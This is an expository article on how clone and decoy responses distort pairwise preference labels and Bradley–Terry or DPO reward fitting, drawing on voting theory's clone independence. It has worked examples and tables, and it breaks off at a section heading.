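# Decoy and clone effects in pairwise preference data for model training

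## How candidate responses become preference labels and a reward

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same request someone preferred. Developers train language models on many of these records so that the models give more of the answers people favour, a practice that developed under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Decoy and clone effects are changes that other answers cause in the records or in what a model learns from them. A clone is an exact or near copy of an answer already under consideration. A decoy is an inferior answer that almost nobody picks but that changes how people choose between the others. Voting theorists studied clones, and consumer researchers studied decoys, decades before either concerned people who train chatbots.

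### From one prompt to stored pairs

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the developer has these two responses:

- A: "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- B: "Boil it for ten minutes, or eleven if the egg is large, then leave it in cold water for five. The cold water stops the yolk cooking and makes the shell easier to peel."

A is quicker to read and B tells you more, so sensible people will disagree about them.

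Both belong to the candidate pool, which is the set of responses the developer draws on for comparisons on this prompt. In the setup that Cai and Li (2025) call canonical in *Users as Annotators*, the pool is two independent samples from the model under training. Many pools draw on more models. The human-labelled dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on 17, with two used for any given prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models and *TaP* (2025) uses 65.

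The choice set is the group of responses that an annotator, or an AI judge (a language model doing the annotator's job), sees together when making one judgement. It can be far smaller than the pool. *TaP* sorts 65 responses into five clusters and keeps one from each, which reduces the number of possible pairs from 2,080 to ten. HelpSteer3's annotators saw two responses at a time. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, saw between four and nine, to speed up collection (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Four-way comparisons go back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reports that members of its research team agreed with one another on them only about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. AI judges can also see more than two responses at once. *UltraFeedback*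 (2023) has GPT-4 score four in a single prompt, and the judge prompt in *Are You Sure?* (2024) asks for a ranking of seven.

The judgement may be a choice, a rating or a ranking, but it nearly always ends up as pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues turned a ranking of $K$ responses into all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs (six for four responses, 36 for nine) and dropped the ties. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), an AI judge gives responses whole-number scores (1 to 10 for helpfulness), and only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a pair. Either way, the stored pair usually doesn't record which other responses were shown, so "B over A" looks the same in the file whether the annotator saw only those two or seven others as well.

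### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Developers mostly turn pairs into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $i$ one score $r_i$. In the form set out by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

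Put another way, the two responses share the probability in proportion to $e^{r_i}$ and $e^{r_j}$. The log-odds of preferring one response to another therefore equal the difference of their scores, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model is a language model rebuilt to output such a score for any prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the average of this loss over the stored pairs as small as possible:

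$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right).$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 prefer B. If the model scores the two equally, the loss on every label is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If it scores B one point higher, the loss is 0.313 on each of the 73 labels for B and 1.313 on each of the 27 for A, for an average of 0.583. If it scores B three points higher, the loss on each label for A grows to 3.049, which raises the average to 0.859. The average is lowest when the gap is $\log(73/27)$, about 0.99. The fitted gap therefore reflects how the votes split, which need not match how much better B is for any one person.

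With two responses, the model can reproduce any split. A third response, C, restricts it, because each response has only one score and the gaps between scores must add up. If B is one point above A and A is one point above C, the model must predict that B beats C 88% of the time ($\sigma(2)$). Real labels often don't satisfy this constraint. The fitted scores are then a compromise among the three comparisons, and the gap between A and B depends partly on how each of them did against C.

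Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its derivation rewrites the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, $\beta$ a constant, and $Z(x)$ a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the loss for a pair is again $-\log\sigma$ of a difference. DPO is the Bradley–Terry model with the scores kept inside the language model, and it inherits the requirement that gaps add up. It is also in wide use: the LLM-jp-4 developers train with it, and *Jais 2* (2026), which describes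 DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that did the same.

### Clones, near-duplicates and decoys

Now add two more answers to the egg question:

- A′: "Boil it for ten minutes, then chill it in cold water."
- D: "Boil it for around ten minutes or so, and after that it should be done."

In preference data, a clone is a response that every annotator values the same as another. A near-duplicate, or approximate clone, is so close to another response that every annotator values the two almost equally, as with A′ and A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the similar example of a response with one adjective swapped for a synonym. It defines approximate clones as responses whose texts are close on some measure of distance and which all annotators value about equally. It connects these two conditions by assuming that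 the difference between any annotator's valuations of two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This is surely reasonable for "cool" and "chill", but changing "ten" to "two" can ruin an answer. Similar wording is therefore not enough by itself, and whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the distance measure.

Voting theory defines clones differently, as a group of candidates that no voter separates by ranking an outsider between them. Voters may still prefer one member of the group to another. If every annotator ranked D immediately below A, the two would be clones in the voting sense even though they all prefer A.

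D could act as a decoy. It is longer than A and leaves out the cold water, so it is worse than A on both brevity and content. It is shorter than B but worse on content. That makes A the target, the option a decoy is meant to help, and B the competitor, the option it is meant to hurt. If adding D raises the share of people who choose A, the result is an attraction effect, which experimenters have reported for consumer products. Although D is worse than A, it is a decoy only if adding it changes how people choose between A and B, and only an experiment can establish that.

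### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

Clone and decoy effects are usually described as violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a name that covers two different conditions.

The version due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce concerns the probabilities with which people choose. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, write it as follows, for any two responses $x$ and $x'$ and any two choice sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{X}'$ that contain them both:

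$$\frac{P(x \mid \mathcal{X})}{P(x' \mid \mathcal{X})} = \frac{P(x \mid \mathcal{X}')}{P(x' \mid \mathcal{X}')}.$$

Under Luce's rule, if annotators who see only A and B split 27 to 73, the odds between A and B must still be 27 to 73 after A′ is added. This is implausible because the people who like a short answer will divide between A and A′, which might leave A with 14 votes to B's 73. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text break the rule, since almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger choice sets makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so it always obeys the rule.

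Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In the example, A fell from 27 to 14, which violates IIA but not regularity. Regularity holds in any population whose members each have a fixed ranking and pick the highest-ranked option available, because an added option can only take choices away from the others. If adding D had instead raised A from 27 to 35, no mixture of fixed rankings could have produced the change. A model that allows for different groups of annotators can therefore account for clones, but a decoy effect this strong requires a model in which the choice set changes how people evaluate the options.

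Luce's rule places no constraint on data made only of two-way choices, because it compares choices from different sets that share two options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* calls the axiom vacuous for binary choice and points to another condition, the product rule, that applies to binary choice instead. The product rule amounts to the requirement above that log-odds add up from pair to pair.

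Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name comes from voting theory and constrains the procedure that combines people's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), it requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The list of options stays fixed, and only people's opinions of the other options vary. A preference dataset can satisfy one condition and fail the other. Each annotator's choice between A and B might stay the same whatever else is on the screen, but votes about C could still reverse the order of A's and B's fitted scores. Procaccia and colleagues trace this dependence to a known property of the regularized Bradley–Terry fit (the usual loss plus a penalty on large scores). When every pair is weighted equally, the fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is the share of comparisons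 a response wins, averaged over the pool.

### Pool, choice set and pair

Other responses can therefore influence the final reward at three points in the pipeline, and a remedy at one point may have no effect at another.

The pool determines which other responses each response is compared with. With A, B and C in the pool, half of B's comparisons are against A. If A′ is added, two thirds of B's comparisons are against an A-like answer, even though every label is sincere and no annotator has seen anything odd. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses doesn't outweigh a prompt with four. They also process each prompt's pairs together, because shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit. Neither step rebalances the responses within a prompt, so with A′ in the pool, four of the six pairs still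 compare A or A′ with B or C.

Near-duplicates like A′ should be common. Repeated samples from one model tend to resemble each other, especially when they answer a short factual question. Lambert reports that developers favour data from the model being trained or its close relatives because such data work better, and this tends to make the responses more similar. Using more models adds variety, but probably less than the number of models suggests. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* come from 12 families, chosen for diversity, yet they include successive generations such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Editing can also create near-duplicates, since an edited response may differ from the original by a few words. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators could improve the response they had just preferred, which produced some three-way rankings, with the edited response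 first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Similarity also matters within a single pair. When A is compared with A′, the label is close to a coin toss, but it is recorded like any other. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can be with a ChatGPT screen offering two responses with very similar content. Teams handle such pairs differently. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties but then dropped them, HelpSteer3's six-step scale has no option for a tie, and Meta's team discarded pairs of similar responses.

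A classical decoy effect requires at least three options in view, including a target, a competitor and the decoy. An annotator who has seen only target A and competitor B cannot be influenced by decoy D. A decoy can still affect pairwise data if developers derive the pairs from larger choice sets. If D is one of seven responses in an AI judge's prompt and causes the judge to rank A above B instead of below it, the pair "A over B" carries the effect into training, and nothing in that record links it to D. *UltraFeedback* put four responses into one prompt to make the scores more consistent, but this shared context also makes a decoy effect possible.

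The other way is through memory, since an annotator who rejected D a minute ago may judge A more favourably when it next appears against B. Lambert lists this kind of carry-over among the influences that reward modelling leaves out. Preferences shift over a long run of labelling, but the model treats each label as independent. Both routes were possible in the InstructGPT interface, because labellers scored each output separately on a scale of 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set.

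## Clone independence in voting theory

Voting theorists began studying clones because two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let a third candidate win. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an example from the author's childhood. When he was 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, expecting the two to draw on the same voters. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

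Tideman's definition requires that no voter rank an outsider between two clones or tied with one, and that the set of clones not include every candidate. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one member of the set changes neither whether some member of the set wins nor whether any given outsider wins. Which member of the set wins may change.

Clone independence is meant to ensure that nominating copies of a candidate neither helps nor hurts. Political parties already limit vote splitting by putting up one candidate each, but Tideman objects that this denies the full electorate a choice among similar candidates. Under a clone-independent rule, they could all stand without splitting the vote.

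Copies can help as well as hurt. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, imagine a website where consumers vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak last, and the other 40% rank them in reverse, Nikon is on every ballot and wins. If the site adds a second, similar Sony, the 60% will probably vote for both Sonys, and a Sony wins. They also recall a real case of hostile nomination, in which a Republican operative recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates and admitted that these candidates might take votes from the Democrats.

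### An election with 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | A | B |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 15 | B | C | A |

The Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. A gets 60 points against B and 50 against C, for a total of 110. B gets 40 + 65 = 105 and C gets 50 + 35 = 85, so A wins.

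Now a second C enters, and voters split evenly over which C is better. The 50 voters who prefer A to C give A another 50 points, and the 65 who prefer B to C give B another 65. That leaves A on 160, B on 170 and each C on 135. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and 60 voters out of 100 still prefer A. With $n$ copies of C on the ballot, the two scores are

$$\text{A}: 60 + 50n, \qquad \text{B}: 40 + 65n.$$

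B does better against C than A does, and every copy counts that advantage again. Two copies are enough to put B ahead.

An inferior copy of B helps B even more. If B's supporters nominate a B′ that every voter ranks immediately below B, then B gains a point from all 100 voters and rises to 205, while A gains only 60 and reaches 170. No voter's view of A and B depends on B′, so this result comes entirely from the way Borda counts points, even though it looks like a decoy effect. The weakness matters for preference data because the scores in the standard reward-model fit follow the order of average win rates, which are much like Borda scores, as Procaccia and colleagues point out.

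Plurality counts only first places, so a clone can hurt the candidate it copies. B wins the original election with 40 first places, ahead of C with 35 and A with 25. If a clone of B takes half of B's first places, each has 20 and C wins, even though 65 voters prefer both B and its clone to C.

### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Instant runoff, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and moves each of its ballots to the next surviving candidate. In the original election, A is eliminated first, its 25 ballots move to B, and B beats C by 65 to 35. If two clones replace B and each has 20 first places, one of them is eliminated first. Its ballots all move to the other clone, because no voter ranks another candidate between the two. The remaining clone then has 40 first places, and the count continues as in the original election.

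Tideman proves the general case with the same argument. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots transfer to other clones as long as any remain, so the last clone left has exactly the ballots it would have had if it were the only one nominated.

Tideman's ranked pairs rule works from head-to-head majorities. It takes them from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. In the example, B beats C by 30 votes and A beats B by 20, which fixes the order A, B, C and elects A. Adding a second C creates another 30-vote win for B and another tie with A, but A still wins because the rule never adds margins together. Tideman could prove independence only in the absence of certain ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, found that the original version fails in a small domain of cases and supplied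 a tie-breaking rule that eliminates these failures.

Schulze's rule also uses head-to-head majorities, but it compares two candidates by the strongest chain of wins leading from one to the other, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. These are the winners in the 100-voter election when voters split evenly between the copies:

| Rule | No clones | C cloned | B cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
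| Plurality | B | B | C |
| Borda | A | B | A |
| Instant runoff | B | B | B or its clone |
| Ranked pairs | A | A | A |
| Schulze | A | A | A |

Clone independence evidently doesn't settle who ought to win, since instant runoff and ranked pairs both have it and elect different people.

Most familiar voting rules are not independent of clones. Of the 13 that Tideman examined, only two passed: instant runoff and a rule that declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). The rules that fail include Copeland's, which counts head-to-head wins, and Kemeny's, which chooses the ranking that agrees best with the majorities. No nontrivial rule that awards fixed points for each position on the ballot can pass. Approval voting passes if voters approve either all of the clones or none, but not if some voters approve only their favourite. The minimax rule, which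 elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, works with pairs of clones but can fail with three or more. Tideman thought such failures so improbable that minimax's simplicity might be worth the risk.

Maximal lotteries pass too, but they assign probabilities to candidates instead of naming a winner. (Researchers have since adapted them to training language models.) Write $M(x,y)$ for the number of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if its expected margin against every candidate $y$ is at least zero:

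$$\sum_x p_x M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

In the example, B must have probability zero, or the lottery would lose to A on average. Any split between A and C is maximal if A has at least 60%, because A's 20-vote win over B must make up for C's 30-vote loss to B. The range exists because A and C tie; with an odd number of voters there is always exactly one maximal lottery. If a clone of C is added, the two share C's probability, and A's minimum is still 60%.

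### Composition consistency and the decision to stand

Clone independence doesn't determine which of the clones should win. Suppose B has a clone, B′, and there are 100 voters. Forty put the two Bs first, with 22 preferring B and 18 preferring B′. The other 60 all rank B′ above B. Instant runoff removes B′, which has the fewest first places, and then elects B, although 78 of the 100 voters prefer B′ to B. This doesn't violate clone independence, because one of the Bs wins either way.

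Composition consistency requires the result to match a two-stage contest, in which the clone set first competes as a single candidate and then, if it wins, the same rule chooses among its members alone. For lotteries, each clone's probability must equal the group's probability multiplied by the clone's probability in the inner contest. Random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, is independent of clones but not composition-consistent. It gives the clones B and B′ probabilities of 22% and 18%. A random voter choosing only between B and B′ would pick B′ 78% of the time, so composition consistency would divide the group's 40% into 8.8% for B and 31.2% for B′.

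Composition consistency implies clone independence, but many rules, including Schulze's, satisfy only the weaker condition. If two clones belong to a larger cycle, the chains of wins that connect them through other candidates can be equally strong in both directions. Schulze's rule then declares the clones tied, even though a majority prefers one of them. Maximal lotteries are composition-consistent, and so is ranked pairs with suitable tie-breaking.

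Any rule that treats all candidates alike can also be repaired by applying it first to groups of clones and then within the winning group, level by level if groups contain smaller groups. Tideman had considered a simpler repair, in which officials look for clones, hold a contest among them and delete all but one before the main count. He rejected it as lacking "coherence". One voter can decide whether a group counts as a set of clones, so two almost identical elections can go through different procedures and end with different winners.

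Both conditions affect a candidate's decision whether to stand. Suppose each candidate most wants to win, and otherwise wants the winner to be as close to them as possible, where two candidates are closer if the smallest clone set containing both is smaller. Under a clone-independent rule, standing is then never worse than withdrawing, whatever the others do. Withdrawing could help only if it replaced a winner from outside a clone set with one of the candidate's fellow clones, but under such a rule, deleting a clone cannot change whether the winner comes from the set. Under plurality, by contrast, Charlotte could have made her friend treasurer by withdrawing.

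Composition consistency gives a stronger guarantee, called obvious strategy-proofness. Candidates can decide whether to stand in an order such that the worst outcome of standing is at least as good as the best outcome of withdrawing, so they don't need to predict what the others will do.

### What clone independence costs

The main theoretical drawback is the loss of population consistency, the requirement that if two separate groups of voters each elect the same candidate, they should also elect that candidate when they vote together. Borda and plurality satisfy it, but instant runoff does not. Suppose that in one group 4 voters put B first, 6 put C first, and 3 rank A first and B second. In another, 4 put B first, 6 put A first, and 3 rank C first and B second. B wins each group by 7 to 6 in the final round. When the groups vote together, A and C have nine first places each and B has eight,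 so B is eliminated first. A similar reversal would be awkward for anyone who merges batches of preference labels.

Changing to another non-probabilistic clone-independent rule doesn't help. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves that, under a few mild conditions, no non-probabilistic rule satisfies both population consistency and clone independence. It also proves that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) had established both results for a model based on fractions of an electorate, and the 2026 paper extends them to elections with a finite number of voters.

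Whether chance is acceptable depends on the decision. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, and suggest using lotteries for repeated, low-stakes choices such as where coworkers should have lunch. Maximal lotteries also need chance less often than random dictatorship does, because when one candidate beats all the others head to head, that candidate is certain to be chosen. In simulations with 15 voters that Brandl and colleagues cite, such a candidate existed 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% of the time with 50.

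Instant runoff can also eliminate a candidate who beats every rival head to head, and it can make a candidate lose because a voter ranked them higher. In the 100-voter election, it eliminates A in the first round although A beats B and ties with C. Ranked pairs avoids both problems, which is why Tideman devised it.

### Candidates who are almost clones

A more basic objection is that formal clones need not resemble each other. Tideman's rationale is that voters who never separate a group are ranking as if its members lay arbitrarily close together in some "shared perceptual space". The ballots are consistent with that but don't establish it. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found exact clones in 22 of 48 figure-skating competitions, mainly because there were few judges and their rankings were similar. Two skaters can be adjacent on every ballot because they are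 about equally good, even if they skate very differently. Some adjacency is also unavoidable, since with four candidates at least one pair must be adjacent on at least half the ballots. In the 100-voter election, A and B are adjacent on 85 ballots, though nothing in the example makes them alike.

In large elections, two very similar candidates can fail to count as clones because a single voter separates them by ranking another candidate in between. Delemazure found no exact clones in 1,070 sets of ballots from Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. Near-clones were common, however. On average, 24% of voters separated the closest pair in each election, and almost all pairs separated by at most 20% of voters were from the same party.

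Independence does not extend smoothly to such pairs. Delemazure's proof uses an election like this one:

- 50 voters rank a > b > c
- 50 voters rank c > b > a
- 1 voter ranks a > c > b

Here b and c are exact clones, and only one voter in 101 separates a from b. If a wins, deleting a should make its near-clone b the winner, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If b wins, deleting b should make its clone c the winner, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins, deleting b, a near-clone of a, should leave c the winner, but again a beats c. The rule breaks the condition whoever wins, and the same construction works with any larger number of voters. So no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can meet the condition once even a tiny share of voters may separate the clones.

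Delemazure then tries a weaker condition, under which it must be possible to delete at least one of the two near-clones without changing the result. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all fail even this condition, again with an arbitrarily small share of dissenting voters. With three candidates and a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always pass, and instant runoff passes as long as no more than a third of voters separate the pair. It is not known whether any sensible rule passes with four or more candidates.

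Besides counting the voters who separate a pair, Delemazure also counts how many candidates lie between the two on an average ballot, which distinguishes a voter who puts one outsider between them from a voter who puts 98. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find whole groups of near-clones. A fast algorithm exists if some minimum number of voters must rank the group consecutively. If instead every voter may put up to a fixed number of outsiders among the members, deciding whether a group of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. The problem remains manageable when the permitted number of outsiders is small.

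The worst cases in these proofs are contrived, and rules do better on real ballots. Delemazure's closest dataset to preference data comes from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model to summarize the group's opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these elections, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated rankings at random. Deleting an exact clone never caused a failure under instant runoff or ranked pairs, but it did for 9% of pairs under Borda and plurality. When one of the five people ranked another statement between the pair, instant runoff met the full condition for 85% of pairs and ranked pairs for 83%, compared with 73% for plurality and 71% for Borda. All four figures are probably higher partly because members of many groups ranked the statements almost identically, and removing one statement rarely matters when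 everyone agrees on the best.

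## How duplicates in the pool change a fitted reward

The Bradley–Terry loss makes reward models sensitive to clones in the same way as the Borda count, even when annotators see only two responses at a time and judge each pair consistently.

### Why scores follow average win rates

Take a pool of $m$ responses to one prompt and give every pair equal weight. Write $p(x \succ y)$ for the share of labels that favour $x$ when annotators compare it with $y$. The regularized loss is

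$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r_x - r_y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r_x^2 .$$

The first sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. The second is the penalty on large scores, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without a penalty, a response that won every comparison would have no best score, since raising its score would always reduce the loss. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) restates a 1957 theorem that a finite best fit exists without a penalty if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Here, a single annotator's preference counts as a win. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of preferences meet this condition.

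To find the best scores, look at what one pair contributes. The pair $x, y$ adds

$$-p(x \succ y)\log\sigma(r_x - r_y) - \bigl(1-p(x \succ y)\bigr)\log\sigma(r_y - r_x)$$

to the loss, and the slope of this expression in $r_x$ is $\sigma(r_x - r_y) - p(x \succ y)$, the predicted win share minus the observed one. The penalty has slope $\lambda r_x$. At the minimum all the slopes for $x$ add up to zero, so

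$$\sum_{y \neq x} p(x \succ y) = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma(r_x - r_y) + \lambda r_x .$$

Dividing by $m-1$ turns the two sums into averages:

$$\text{observed average win rate} = \text{fitted average win rate} + \frac{\lambda}{m-1}\, r_x .$$

The fit therefore only has to match each response's average win rate, apart from the penalty term. It doesn't have to reproduce any single comparison.

The ranking follows from the undivided equation. Adding to both sides the half point that $x$ would score against itself turns the right-hand side into $F(r_x)$, where $F(t) = \lambda t + \sum_y \sigma(t - r_y)$ and the sum now covers the whole pool. $F$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when its average win rate is higher, so the fitted rewards rank responses in Borda order.

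Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this ranking result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Procaccia and colleagues gave the system of equations for the penalized fit. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation without a penalty to Zermelo, who published it decades before the first reward models.

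The effect of pool size on the penalty term depends on whether the loss adds up the pairs or averages them. Procaccia and colleagues print the term as $\lambda r_x$, but their loss adds up the pairs, so the term should be $\lambda r_x/m$. The divisor is $m$ because they include a response's comparison with itself in its average. A larger pool then makes a fixed penalty matter less. Siththaranjan and colleagues start from a loss that averages over the pairs, so the term in the equation above becomes $\lambda m r_x/2$ and grows with the pool. Their proof leaves this factor out. None of this affects the order of the scores, but adding responses to a pool while keeping $\lambda$ fixed also changes how far the scores spread.

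The same reasoning covers DPO, which uses the unpenalized version of this loss. In DPO, the Borda order applies to how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference model. Holliday and colleagues caution against treating DPO as Borda voting in every respect, because it violates two conditions on adding voters that the standard probabilistic form of Borda satisfies.

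### A copy of C reverses A and B

In the 100-voter electorate of the previous section, A beats B 60% to 40%, A and C tie, and B beats C 65% to 35%. Suppose these voters are annotators who label every pair. The table gives the average win rates and fitted scores for the original pool and for the pool with a clone of C added. The penalty makes the scores add up to zero and is otherwise small enough to ignore.

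| Response | Win rate (A, B, C) | Score | Win rate (A, B, C, C′) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0% | 0.13 | 53.3% | 0.10 |
| B | 52.5% | 0.07 | 56.7% | 0.20 |
| C | 42.5% | −0.20 | 45.0% | −0.15 |
| C′ | – | – | 45.0% | −0.15 |

Adding duplicates to the pool moves A's fitted reward from 0.07 above B's to 0.10 below it, the same reversal as in the Borda count. A fit to the A–B labels alone would put A ahead by 0.41, so even the fit to the original pool reflects only a small part of A's advantage.

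The reversal comes from 15 of the 100 annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's average win rate is also its average percentile, meaning its percentile in each annotator's own ranking of the pool, averaged over annotators. Most annotators rank C above both A and B or below both, so copies of C move A and B by the same amount. The other 15 rank B first, C second and A third. Each copy of C pushes A one place further below B in their rankings, and no annotator ranks A first, C second and B third, which would offset this.

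Copying the text isn't even necessary. Halpern and colleagues state the result for responses drawn from any distribution, where the average win rate becomes the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. If C makes up a share $w$ of the draws, A's win rate minus B's is

$$0.10\,(1-w) - 0.15\,w ,$$

which is positive only while $w$ is below 40%. C's share was a third in the original pool and a half after cloning. A developer who samples responses from a language model sets $w$ without meaning to, because it is just how often the model happens to give an answer like C.

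*Distortion of AI Alignment* uses the same weighted win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) stresses that DPO still depends on the sampling distribution however much data is collected. In its example, users differ over how long a summary should be, and moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some summaries to others changes which one has the highest average win rate.

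Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice, doesn't stop duplicates from changing the ranking either. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. If a tie counts as half a win, A starts ahead of B by 1.5 wins to 1, but with three copies of C in the pool, A falls behind B by 2.5 wins to 3.

The next stage of training can magnify a gap as small as 0.1. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the relative odds of two responses change by a factor of $e^{10 \times \text{gap}}$. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, a model fitted to the original pool would produce A about twice as often as B, while a model fitted to the cloned pool would produce B nearly three times as often as A.

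### When copies do no harm

Suppose one Bradley–Terry model generates all the labels, so that $p(x \succ y) = \sigma(r^*_x - r^*_y)$ for every pair, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent the scores $r^*$. Those scores match the data on every pair, so they also match any weighted average of the pairs. Ignoring the penalty, copies of C then change only how precisely the fit estimates each score. Such a model can't produce the electorate's preferences. A ties with C and B beats C 65% of the time, so under the model B would also beat A 65% of the time, but B wins only 40%.

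Duplicates cannot reverse the order of two responses under a weaker condition, which follows from the average win rates. If A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other response in the pool, no number of copies can put B ahead, though copies can still change the size of the gap. If B does better than A against some response in the pool, enough copies of that response will put B ahead.

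Disagreement among annotators isn't always a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each annotator's departures from the average valuation are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the learned order matches the order of average valuations, given a mild condition on the distribution. A response with a higher average valuation then does better against every rival, so copying responses doesn't change the order. But an annotator's departures are rarely independent across responses. Someone who likes one short answer will probably like other short answers, and this kind of shared taste lets B do well against C while losing to A.

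They also created a simulation in which the assumption fails. Alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1, and everyone values those below 0.8 at face value. Numbers above 0.8 are contested. Half of the annotators value such a number $a$ at $2a$ and the other half at 0, so its average value is still $a$. The learned scores closely followed the average win rates rather than the average values. An uncontested alternative worth 0.5 wins 60% of the time, so it ranks above a contested one worth 1.0 on average, which wins 55%. Adding more alternatives of one kind to the pool would raise or lower the contested ones in the ranking, even though nobody's values had changed.

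Real datasets also mix incompatible standards. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't indicate which standard was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs consisting of a safe response and a "jailbroken" one that complied with a harmful request. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the jailbroken response 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness labels 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The study did not vary the number of duplicates, so it is evidence that real data meet one of the conditions for harm, but not that clones have caused any harm there.

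Copies can matter even without disagreement if the model is too limited to fit the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) has an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and produces the responses in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the first response without lowering the second. The results depend on how often each pair appears:

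| Comparisons (1 v 2, 2 v 3, 1 v 3) | Probability of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the first row, the 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up to separate them, which makes the best response the least likely. Clones could easily produce such counts. If a pool held ten copies each of responses 1 and 3 and one of response 2, and annotators compared every pair, the comparisons between different responses would be in exactly this ratio. Balanced counts make the best response the most likely, but they don't fully make up for the missing flexibility, because response 3 still ranks above response 1.

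A real reward model has billions of parameters rather than one, but it still has to score unseen responses by their resemblance to others, so its scores can't all be set independently. How much this matters for near-duplicates is an empirical question.

### A definition of robustness, and a proof of failure

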